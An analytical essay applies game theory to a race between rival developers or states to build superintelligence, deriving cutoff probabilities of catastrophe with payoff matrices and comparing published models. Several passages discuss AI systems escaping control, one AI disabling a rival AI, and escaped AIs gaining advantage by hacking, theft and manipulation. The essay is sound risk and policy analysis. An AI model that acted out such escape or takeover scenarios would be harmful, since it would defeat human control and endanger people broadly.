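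The 97 percent figure depends heavily on two assumptions that Bostrom later relaxes. One is that a distant year of life is worth as much as a near one. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, his formulas give a cutoff of about 44 percent. The other is that the only alternative to launching now is never launching. If people can wait while safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, an immediate launch is best only when the risk is below about 19 percent, even without discounting. If safety work halves the risk every year, that cutoff is about 3 percent. So a person who cares only about living longer can still have a low cutoff if waiting makes the AI safer.

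The figures also depend on who is waiting. For someone with ten years left to live instead of 40, and with the risk falling by 10 percent a year, launching immediately is best if the initial risk is no higher than about 48 percent. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that hardly anyone has these preferences. He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse. People also care about future generations, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a risk.

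In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not endorse this way of valuing outcomes as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist, since they spend far more on present comforts than on nuclear waste or the climate. A critic replies that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any, and that almost any politician would regard worldwide infertility as a catastrophe even if everyone now alive lived out a happy life. This seems right, and it means that D for a government is larger than the remaining years of its citizens.

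W is also very large for anyone who counts the resources of the reachable universe as part of the prize. For them, the first cutoff approaches 100 percent only if holding back means giving up those resources for good. If holding back only delays expansion, V is almost as large as W, and the cutoff falls to roughly the risk that remains after the delay. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best for someone who gives future generations full weight, as long as the delays reduce the risk of extinction.

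A person who thinks on this scale may also not mind much who wins. A commenter on Papenhausen's post argued that a rival who shares many of one's values would probably create a future with most of what one wants. That makes L small or negative, which widens the deadlock range.

Many advocates of racing argue from national survival instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the claim, from an essay by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Someone who believes this assigns a very large value to L. That rules out a deadlock and increases the loss from misplaced trust, but it doesn't change the first cutoff.

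Katzke and Futerman (2024) base their case for a trust dilemma on the assumption that states put their survival first. The matrix supports their case. A state that wants only to survive gains little from winning, because it survives just as well if nobody builds superintelligence. If W is 0.1, the first cutoff is 1.1 percent. The survival argument for racing therefore rests on the fear that the rival will race. A government might answer that restraint could break down later and that only victory would make it permanently safe. That answer assumes a low V, which the government would have to justify.

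*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a disaster that affects the two firms only by ending their profits, and notes that restraint would be easier if the firms also counted the harm to society. In the base matrix, a company that cares only about profit has a first cutoff of 91 percent if its existing business is worth a tenth of what it would gain by winning.

Binder concludes from gaps like this one that a new safety technique can increase the danger if selfish actors accept more risk than is good for humanity. The technique might lower the probability of catastrophe just enough for a selfish actor to go ahead, while leaving it too high for everyone else.

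Which of these valuations matters in practice depends on who decides. Papenhausen thinks government officials are not yet considering life extension, although the heads of AI companies may be. A commenter replied that officials will start considering it at about the same time as they start taking extinction seriously, since both follow from believing that superintelligence is possible. If so, evidence that raises their estimate of q could also raise their W, and therefore the cutoff that q has to exceed.

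### The cutoffs compared

Each row of the table changes one value in the running example. Both sides prefer mutual racing below the deadlock cutoff, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma between the two cutoffs.

| Change to the running example | Deadlock cutoff | First cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 10% |
| Mutual restraint is worth 0.3 | none | 7% |
| Mutual restraint is worth −0.2 | 2.2% | 12% |
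| Winning is worth 2 | 5.3% | 18% |
| Winning is worth 0.1 | none | 1.1% |
| Losing costs 0.5 | 2.7% | 10% |
| Losing costs 9 | none | 10% |
| The loser gains 0.5 | 7.7% | 10% |
| The loser gains 1 | 10% | 10% |
| One side has an 80% chance of winning | 6.25% for that side, none for its rival | 10% |

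## The probability at which neither side wants to race at all

So far, two racers have been no more dangerous than one, so a side that refuses to race against a racer gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. If a second racer does add to the danger, staying out reduces it, and A may do better to let B win than to race too. The second cutoff is the probability of catastrophe above which this happens. When the probability is above both cutoffs, holding back is the dominant choice and the game is harmony.

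### How much danger a second racer must add

Let q₁ be the probability of catastrophe when one side races and q₂ the probability when both do. If B races and A holds back, A's expected payoff is −(1 − q₁)L − q₁D. If both race, it is (1 − q₂)(W − L)/2 − q₂D. A does better to hold back when

(q₂ − q₁)D > (1 − q₁)L + (1 − q₂)(W − L)/2.

The left side is the expected harm that A adds by joining the race. The right side is what A gains from having an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat.

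If the second racer adds no danger, the left side is zero and, as in the base matrix, there is no second cutoff below 100 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds, in a different model, that the loss from catastrophe cancels out.

When W and L are equal, the last term of the condition vanishes, and A should hold back if its entry would raise the probability of catastrophe by more than (1 − q₁)L/D. In the running example, that is 8.9 percentage points when a lone racer already brings a risk of 20 percent. (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has a similar cutoff, which it calls the "unilateral break" threshold.)

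### When either AI can escape

Suppose both sides finish their AIs and each AI escapes independently with probability q. The world avoids catastrophe only if both AIs stay under control, which happens with probability (1 − q)². The probability of catastrophe is therefore q₂ = 1 − (1 − q)², or 36 percent when q is 20 percent.

| q = 20%, either AI can escape | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
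| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −2.6 | −3.24, −3.24 |

Only the bottom right cell differs from the earlier matrix for 20 percent, where mutual racing gave each side −1.8. That matrix was an assurance game. Now A prefers to hold back even if B races, because −2.6 is better than −3.24. The same is true of B, so this is a harmony game.

To find the cutoff, note that q₂ − q₁ is now q(1 − q). With W equal to L, the condition becomes q(1 − q)D > (1 − q)L, and dividing both sides by (1 − q)D leaves

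q > L/D.

In the running example, this cutoff is 1/9, or 11.1 percent. The first cutoff is still 10 percent, because it applies when only one side races. The assurance game therefore covers only the range from 10 to 11.1 percent, whereas before it covered the range from 10 percent to almost 100 percent. At 10.5 percent, for example, A gets −0.05 by racing alone and 0 if both sides hold back. If the other side races, A gets −1.79 by racing and −1.84 by holding back.

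The range is so narrow because two independent AIs are nearly twice as dangerous as one when q is small. If one racer creates a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, A should hold back once a second racer would raise the risk above 20 percent. If the two AIs fail independently, the second racer raises it to 19 percent, just below that threshold.

Papenhausen described this case in a comment under *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, not in the post itself. A reader had proposed a "Doomsday" game in which everyone is ruined if anyone builds. Papenhausen replied that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause catastrophe, harmony would cover "the whole top part of the probability distribution". The lower boundary of that range would depend on how likely the loser's AI was to cause catastrophe.

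Suppose the winner keeps control of its AI but the loser's AI escapes. The winner may stop the escaped AI, so it causes catastrophe with probability p. If W equals L, the second cutoff is L/(pD).

| Chance that the winner stops an escaped rival AI | Second cutoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 22.2% |
| 75% | 44.4% |
| 89% or more | none below 100% |

So the second cutoff can disappear even if the winner can't stop every later AI. In the running example, stopping eight out of nine is enough.

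### When competition makes each AI less safe

A racer with a close rival may also skip tests or ignore warnings, which makes its AI more dangerous than a lone racer's. Suppose competition makes each AI 1.5 times as likely to escape, and either AI can cause catastrophe. Then q₂ is 1 − (1 − 1.5q)², and the second cutoff falls to 5.6 percent. In the matrix below, a lone racer's AI has an 8 percent chance of escaping, and each AI has a 12 percent chance if both sides race.

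| q = 8%, rising to 12% for each AI if both race | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1.64, 0.2 |
| **A races** | 0.2, −1.64 | −2.03, −2.03 |

This is a game of chicken. If B holds back, A wants to race, since 0.2 is better than 0. If B races, A would rather lose, since −1.64 is better than −2.03.

In chicken, each side gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what. A government might announce a crash program, or commit money it cannot easily withdraw, hoping its rival will give up. If both do this and neither backs down, both race, which is the worst outcome for each. An agreement to hold back would need a penalty for racing larger than 0.2.

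Very little corner-cutting is enough to remove the assurance range. If a lone racer's AI has a 10 percent chance of escaping, the range disappears once competition raises that chance to 10.6 percent for each AI, because the combined risk then reaches 20 percent.

Corner-cutting can also produce a second cutoff when only the winner's AI matters. If competition multiplies the winner's risk by 1.5, the second cutoff is 18.2 percent. If competition doubles the risk, the second cutoff is 10 percent, the same as the first, so the game changes directly from a prisoner's dilemma to harmony.

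| If both sides race | Second cutoff | Type of game as q rises |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's AI matters, with the same risk | none below 100% | prisoner's dilemma to 10%, then assurance |
| Only the winner's AI matters, with 1.5 times the risk | 18.2% | prisoner's dilemma to 10%, assurance to 18.2%, then harmony |
| Either AI can escape, with the same risk each | 11.1% | prisoner's dilemma to 10%, assurance to 11.1%, then harmony |
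| Either AI can escape, with 1.5 times the risk each | 5.6% | prisoner's dilemma to 5.6%, chicken to 10%, then harmony |

### How the cost of losing sets the cutoff

The cost of losing has no effect on the first cutoff, but it largely determines the second. When either AI can escape independently and there is no corner-cutting, the general formula is

q = (W + L) / (2D + W − L).

If the penalty for losing is 3 instead of 1, the second cutoff rises from 11.1 to 25 percent. At a 20 percent probability of catastrophe, the game is then an assurance game rather than the harmony game in the running example.

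| q = 20%, losing costs 3 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −4.2, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −4.2 | −3.88, −3.88 |

A still prefers to hold back if B does, but if B races, A prefers to race too, since racing gives −3.88 and holding back gives −4.2. At 30 percent, holding back against a racer gives −4.8 and racing gives −5.08, so A prefers to hold back whatever B does, and the game is harmony.

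If the penalty for losing is only 0.2, the second cutoff is 6.4 percent, which is below the first. Between 6.4 and 10 percent, the game is chicken, as in the matrix for 8 percent.

| q = 8%, losing costs 0.2 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −0.90, 0.20 |
| **A races** | 0.20, −0.90 | −1.04, −1.04 |

A side with little to lose from its rival's victory would still like to win, but not if that means adding a second dangerous AI to the first. (At this value of L there is also a deadlock below 2.2 percent, with a prisoner's dilemma from there to 6.4 percent.)

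Chicken appears whenever the harm from losing is less than WD/(2W + D), which is 0.82 in the running example. The example sets that harm at 1, which isn't far above the threshold, so a modest disagreement about how bad losing would be can determine whether two rivals face a problem of trust or a game of Chicken.

At the other extreme, the second cutoff reaches 100 percent when losing is as bad as catastrophe. A government that regards foreign domination as no better than extinction will race against a rival that is racing at any probability of catastrophe short of certainty, even if its own AI adds to the danger. The argument from national survival is strongest in this case, but it requires comparing L with D, which its advocates seldom do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's dominance, which would favor holding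 back more strongly than their payoff matrices do.

### Whether the winner could stop a second AI

The case for ignoring the loser's AI is that the winner would prevent it from being built. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a side with superintelligence could use threats or military force to shut down every other AI program. If the winner could do so before its rival finished, the loser's AI would never exist.

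In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AIs that each want to survive and gain power. The first disables the second if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defense. If the average lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defense takes 3, the first AI almost certainly prevails. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defense takes 3, its chance of prevailing is about 0.3 percent. If both AIs develop at the same speed, that speed doesn't affect the outcome, so a fast takeoff doesn't by itself give the first one a monopoly.

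Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to take less time than either defenses or the lag, which favors the first AI. But they assume the attacking AI acts on its own as soon as it can. A controlled AI would need its owner's permission, and the owner might hesitate to attack another nuclear power. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that a defensive AI would have to obey the law, while a hostile one could break into servers, steal money and manipulate people. If attackers have the advantage and the controlled AI waits to be provoked, an AI that escapes would have that advantage instead.

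The same post adds that defenders must hold every domain where a victory would be enough for a takeover, while an attacker needs to win only one. It ends by calling the balance uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues that attacks may outpace defenses at first, even with technologies that eventually favor the defender. This temporary gap could last long enough for a catastrophe.

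The winner's lead may also be too small to give it control over its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would be enough, and suggest that a side might need to be many steps ahead. Rivals could close the gap by stealing the leading AI or sabotaging the project that built it. The winner's AI might also become harder to control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an aligned AI may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

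All this makes it hard to be confident that a winner would stop eight out of nine escaped rivals, as the running example requires, but a figure of zero would be just as hard to defend. The assumption that only the winner's AI matters is less plausible the closer the two sides are, which is also when they have most reason to race.

### Whether a second racer adds danger in other ways

Independence is also a strong assumption. Rival developers may use similar methods, which would tend to work or fail together. If a player's 20 percent is the chance that every current method fails, then either both AIs escape or neither does. A second racer then adds no risk, and the second cutoff disappears. If the 20 percent reflects separate mistakes, such as a missed warning in one laboratory, the formula that assumes independence fits better.

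A second AI might even reduce the danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned with human values. They would rather have many AIs, about a tenth of them on humanity's side, than depend on a single one. They concede that long wars among AIs could kill bystanders. With only two racers, the most favorable version of this idea is that one controlled AI can protect everyone. The probability of catastrophe would then be q², or 4 percent when q is 20 percent, and A would have a reason to race against B for the public's benefit. But this version requires a defense that can defeat an escaped superintelligence, and whether such a defense is possible is disputed.

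The premise that racers cut corners has better support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who adopt it, cite earlier work in its favor and add that much safety research consists of tests that show when an AI is too dangerous to develop further or release. Such tests are of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that falling behind drove players toward unsafe development. Each player's risk of disaster fell only on that player, so the experiment is evidence about how racers behave under pressure, not about how much danger they create for each other.

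A race could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues fear that racing would encourage states to hand nuclear decisions to AI and make each side afraid of a sudden shift in power. The risk of war is separate from the risk of losing control, but it has the same effect as a higher q₂ in the condition for the second cutoff, because it adds to the harm A can expect from joining.

One objection is that most of the danger exists once a rival is racing, so joining adds only a little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a side should do if it is certain that its opponent will race whatever happens. They reply that no side is ever certain of this, since holding back makes the opponent less likely to race. The reply is reasonable, but it does not settle what a side should do if it were certain. For the objection to hold in the running example at 20 percent, joining would have to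 add less than 8.9 percentage points to the risk. None of these works estimates the increase.

### A leader's reason to slow down

Fudenberg and Koh find a second cutoff in a model where two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends only on how far the more capable firm has moved ahead of safety research, so the trailing firm adds no danger. When the risk is low, both firms race. In a middle range, either mutual racing or mutual restraint can be an equilibrium, as in an assurance game. When the risk is high, constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

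There is an upper cutoff because the leader can reduce the risk on its own. If it slows to the pace of safety research, the risk disappears until its rival catches up. Above the upper cutoff, that safe interval is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead that it gives up, even if the rival never slows down and the leader later resumes racing. In one example from the middle range, where the risk is 10 percent below the upper cutoff, the leader keeps racing because this earns it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit rate, slightly more than the 0.3396 it would earn by slowing down until the rival catches up.

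The base matrix cannot represent this strategy, because each side chooses once and the danger is the same whoever is ahead. The result is still consistent with the condition derived above, which depends on whether A's racing adds to the danger when B is also racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's racing does add to the danger. The follower has no such reason to slow down, since its AI is not the one creating the risk. It also has a reason to hurry, because the leader is less willing to wait when the follower takes longer to catch up.

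## Published models that add speed, safety effort and an unequal lead

In the base matrix, neither side can slow down a little, spend more on safety or start with a lead. Researchers modeled these possibilities well before the current debate over cutoffs. The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016.

In that model, several teams compete to build the first superintelligent AI, and each chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions make a disaster less likely but slow the team down, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer of them. Many later models include this choice, which *Information Hazards in AI Races* calls a "safety-performance tradeoff".

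Suppose there are two teams, that full precautions reduce a team's capability by one unit, and that losing is as bad as a disaster. The leader is ahead by 0.2 units, and both teams know it. If the leader takes half of the possible precautions, its AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. The laggard can then win by taking slightly less than 30 percent of the precautions, and it prefers a nearly 30 percent chance of a safe victory to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its precautions to 20 percent, where the laggard can't overtake it even by taking none. This leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster, and the chance is higher if the lead is smaller.

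The laggard in this example knows exactly how many precautions it must give up to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that teams can become more dangerous when they know more about each other's progress. They also assumed that catastrophe is no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. The later models allow catastrophe to be much worse, which makes restraint easier to justify.

### When holding back means building more slowly

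In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that diverts resources from reducing risk. One of the two is certain to build AGI whatever they choose. Holding back therefore means building more slowly, whereas in *The AI race is not a prisoner’s dilemma* it means not building at all.

Let W be the value of building AGI first, and G what the other country gains once the winner has it (a negative L in the earlier formulas). If only one country accelerates, the slower one wins with probability x, which is below one half. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of winning. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger that haste creates.

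| A's payoff | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | (W + G)/2 | xW + (1 − x)G − c |
| **A races** | (1 − x)W + xG − c | (W + G)/2 − c |

If B holds back, A does better to hold back too when

c > (0.5 − x)(W − G).

The right side is what A gains by accelerating. A's chance of being first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first is worth W − G more than being second. If W is 1, G is 0.2 and x is 0.2, accelerating raises A's chance from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

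| Shared cost c | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.26 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | the first cutoff |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.14 | assurance game |

If catastrophe means a loss of 9, a c of 0.24 corresponds to a risk of 2.7 percent. That is much lower than the 10 percent in the base matrix, but it includes only the risk that accelerating adds. AGI arrives even if both countries hold back, and it may be dangerous even when built slowly. That baseline danger lowers all four payoffs equally, so it doesn't affect the choice.

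A government that thinks catastrophe is more likely can therefore have less reason to slow down. Suppose it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if either country accelerates and 28 percent if neither does. The added risk is 2 percentage points, c is 0.18, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it instead thinks the chances are 5 percent and 1 percent, the added risk is 4 percentage points, c is 0.36, and the game is an assurance game.

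The loser's payoff also matters again. It dropped out of the first cutoff in the base matrix because nobody can lose to a rival who doesn't build, but in the RAND model a country can lose to a rival who holds back. Abraham and colleagues consider only positive payoffs for the loser, but the formula also works for negative ones. If the loser's payoff is −1, the cutoff is 0.6, or 6.7 percentage points of added risk. If it is −9, the cutoff is 3, or 33 points. So the argument from national survival is much stronger against an agreement that only slows AGI down than against one that stops it.

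Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium however large c is. Once B accelerates, A loses c whatever it does. By accelerating too, A raises its chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent, which is again worth 0.24, and loses nothing more. As in the base matrix, this follows from assuming that a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if it did. In the example, if the second racer added more than 0.24 to A's loss, holding back would become dominant for any c above the first cutoff.

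In *Who's Driving?* (2025), Young argues that shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part, which makes it possible to design arrangements where cooperation is the dominant strategy. Growing returns alone aren't enough, because the first developer to cooperate gains the least from it, as in an assurance game. Young also proposes automated deterrence, which could supply the missing incentive by penalizing developers who stay out.

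Abraham and colleagues mention that haste could backfire if minor accidents provoked a public backlash that stalled the country responsible. If this made the slower country more likely to win, x would be above one half and holding back would be the dominant strategy in their model. They consider this unlikely.

### When the two sides choose again and again

Abraham and colleagues also present a version with many rounds. In each round the countries choose a pace. If AGI then arrives, the game ends with the payoffs above. Otherwise, both collect an interim return from their improved AI and choose again. Let n be the chance that a round passes without AGI.

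Suppose first that each country picks one pace and keeps it. If the interim returns are the same at either pace, the cutoff is still 0.24. But if accelerating alone earns 0.01 more per round than mutual restraint, and n is 90 percent, the cutoff rises to 0.33, because a country can expect nine rounds before AGI arrives. Small commercial gains from moving fast can therefore raise the cutoff considerably when AGI is far off. If the careful pace is more profitable, the interim returns lower the cutoff instead.

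Countries that can react to each other may do better. Under what game theorists call a grim trigger, both hold back until one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate for good. With equal interim returns, the cutoff becomes

c > (1 − n)(0.5 − x)(W − G).

If n is 90 percent, that is 0.024, or less than 0.3 percentage points of added risk. A country that cheats has an advantage for only one round, in which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, but it faces the whole added danger because both countries will accelerate until AGI arrives. The threat is believable because accelerating is the best reply to a rival who accelerates.

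The result depends on the rival catching the cheater quickly. If the rival needs ten rounds to notice, AGI has a 65 percent chance of arriving before then, and the cutoff is 0.16. If the rival never notices, the cutoff is back at 0.24. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion in a model where firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead in secret and makes restraint harder to sustain.

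This seems to conflict with the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* that information about rivals is dangerous, but the models differ in when players can act on what they know. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's teams choose their precautions once, so a team that knows how far behind it is can use that information to decide which precautions to drop. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other continuously and can speed up when a rival does, so secrecy mostly helps a firm that wants to cheat.

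The grim trigger also works only if AGI is not too close. Abraham and colleagues keep n constant, but note that it could change as technology advances. If c is 0.1, an agreement holds when AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in the next round (n is 90 percent), but fails once that chance exceeds 42 percent. If both countries foresee that point, the agreement fails sooner, because neither has a reason to hold back in the last round before the breakdown, and therefore neither has one in the round before that.

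Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND. Root models the United States and China, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Root then adds the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse.

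The two RAND models probably disagree because they allow different moves. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries can punish each other only by speeding up, so a cheated country can always respond. A country that fears a decisive new weapon or a first strike can't be sure it will get the chance to respond.

Root's final version adds existential and systemic risks, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, that accumulate over time. These could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. A 2 percent annual risk adds up to 9.6 percent over five years and 18 percent over ten. In the running example, a government would want to race against a rival who held back if it counted only the next year's risk, but not if it counted the risk over the whole decade.

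### A pause that one side still wins

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives the two sides unequal capabilities and examines how bad catastrophe must be before they pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − a, where a is the winner's advantage. If a is 1, the winner takes everything. D is the harm from catastrophe. The winner's AI escapes with probability q if the winner has raced, and never escapes if the winner has paused. The paper sets q at 15 percent, based on expert surveys.

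A contest function turns the gap in capability into a chance of winning. If the leader is ahead by Δ and both sides make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

The paper calls σ technological uncertainty. A slight lead almost guarantees victory when σ is small but leaves the chances close to even when σ is large. For example, a lead of 0.2 gives an 88 percent chance of winning if σ is 0.1, but only 73 percent if σ is 0.2. A side that races while its rival pauses gets a boost equal to q. If q is 0.15 and σ is 0.1, this boost raises an evenly matched side's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

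Let k be a player's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. Pausing is then the best reply to a rival who pauses if

D ≥ (a/q)(1 − e^(−q/σ))k − 1,

and the best reply to a rival who races if

D ≥ ((1 − q)a/q)(e^(q/σ) − 1)k − 1.

Both formulas compare how much racing raises a side's chance of winning with the chance q that a win by racing becomes a catastrophe. For evenly matched sides, k is 0.5. If the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when catastrophe is less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good, an assurance game when it is between 1.59 and 8.86 times as bad, and a harmony game above that. If the winner's advantage is 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.81 and 5.91.

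The upper threshold exists because a side that pauses makes the outcome safer even if its rival races. The pausing side has an 18 percent chance of winning, and there is no catastrophe if it wins, so pausing alone lowers the total risk from 15 to 12 percent. In the base matrix, a side that holds back has no chance of winning, so it can't reduce the risk.

These thresholds use a different scale from the running example, where catastrophe has a payoff of −9. In the paper, losing without a catastrophe is worth zero when the winner takes everything. In the running example, winning is 2 points better than losing and catastrophe is 8 points worse, so D is 8/2 = 4 on the paper's scale. That is between the two thresholds, so the game is an assurance game. The matrix below gives its payoffs in the running example's units.

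| Risk 15%, evenly matched sides | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −1.62, −0.59 |
| **A races** | −0.59, −1.62 | −1.35, −1.35 |

At the same risk, the base matrix gives −0.5 for racing alone, −1.35 for mutual racing and −2.2 for holding back alone. The main difference is that holding back alone is less damaging here, because the side that holds back might still win.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

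*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* sorts outcomes into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both sides pause, in Preemption both race, and in Subversion the leader pauses while the laggard races. Trust is an assurance game, in which each side does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. The table applies the threshold formulas to three sizes of lead, assuming that σ is 0.1 and the winner takes everything. Its costs are multiples of the value of a safe win.

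| Lead | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86: both pause or both race | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31: both pause or both race | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.35 | 1.35 to 3.56: leader pauses, laggard races | above 3.56 |

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing. Even with the risk of catastrophe, this raises its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. The leader could restore its 88 percent chance of winning by racing too, but its expected payoff would then be 0.45. If it pauses, it has a 62 percent chance of a safe win and an expected payoff of 0.51.

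The problem of trust disappears once the leader would have more than a 79 percent chance of winning on equal terms. At any cost high enough for the laggard to consider pausing, the leader's choice then no longer depends on what it expects the laggard to do. Mutual pausing also becomes the only equilibrium at a much lower cost, 3.56 compared with 8.86 for evenly matched sides.

At a lead of 0.2, in the range where both race, the leader would pause if the laggard did. Even this range is therefore not an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and a penalty on the laggard alone would be enough to make an agreement hold.

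In the base matrix, the stronger side was the one that might refuse an agreement, because mutual restraint would mean giving up a probable victory. But in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a pause preserves the leader's advantage, so the leader welcomes it and the laggard resists. Which side objects to a real agreement would depend on whether the agreement stops the race or only makes it slower and safer.

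### What the model means by uncertainty, pausing and risk

Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for evenly matched sides from 1.59 to 0.76 and from 8.86 to 2.16. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* takes this as a sign that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more rational. But one side always wins in the model, however large σ is, and σ only determines how reliably the faster or more capable side wins.

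Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible wouldn't move either threshold. If both sides thought there was only a 50% chance that anyone could build it, the expected gains and losses from racing would both be halved. The calculation therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that rivals are more willing to pause when extra speed doesn't guarantee victory.

A pause in the paper's model only slows the builders down. The paper opens with the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which goes further and calls for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus that development will be safe.

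The distinction between a pause and a ban hardly matters for evenly matched sides, since equal chances of +1 and −1 average 0, which is also the value of a ban in the running example. But it matters a lot to a leader. With a lead of 0.2 and σ at 0.1, mutual pausing is worth 0.76 to the leader in the units of the running example. If the risk from racing is 5 percent, breaking the pause would lower its payoff to 0.39. Under a ban that the other side observes, the same leader would get 0 by complying and 0.5 by building alone. So we can't conclude from the model that a leader who would accept the paper's pause would also respect a ban.

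The most serious problem is that the model uses one number for both danger and speed. A racer's speed boost equals its risk of catastrophe, so raising the risk from 15 to 30 percent also doubles the boost. That is reasonable when the sides are deciding how many safety tests to skip, but misleading when they have learned that AI is harder to control than they thought, because learning this doesn't make either side faster.

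The table compares the published formulas with a version that keeps the boost at 0.15 whatever the risk. The sides are evenly matched and σ is 0.1.

| Risk from racing | Mutual pause stable, as published | Pausing dominant, as published | Mutual pause stable, boost fixed | Pausing dominant, boost fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 | 6.77 | 32.08 |
| 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
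| 30% | 0.58 | 21.27 | 0.29 | 3.06 |

In the published version, greater risk makes it harder to justify pausing against a racer, because racing also brings more speed. If the speed boost is held fixed, greater risk makes pausing easier to justify in both cases.

Fixing the boost also makes it possible to calculate cutoff probabilities. In the running example, mutual pausing becomes stable at a 7.8 percent risk and pausing becomes dominant at 25.8 percent. If σ is 0.2, those figures are 5.3 and 10.0 percent. The first cutoff is close to the base matrix's 10 percent in both cases. The second varies far more because it depends on a pausing side's chance against a racer.

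### How fast several companies would go

Companies choose how fast to go, not just whether to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If each company spends half its computing power on capability research, the race lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three follow the same rule, chosen to be best for them jointly, the race lasts 69 months and has a 4.1 percent chance of catastrophe. The 75 percent figure is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not an estimate.

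The companies go too fast because each counts only its own third of the harm its speed causes, and because each wants to win the commercial prize. Gan compares these reasons by asking how much a month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger over the whole race, before a company will accept it. Without a prize, a reduction of 0.0075 would be enough. At racing speed, a month's delay would lower the hazard by 0.083, more than ten times as much, but the companies are still unwilling to slow down.

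Gan attributes the difference to the prize. That conclusion is partly built into the method, because Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes the companies spend half their computing power on capability research. If the race would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no level leads them to spend half. The prize also accounts for less of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule when the danger is smaller. By Gan's average measure, its share is 65 percent when the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent when that risk is 25 percent.

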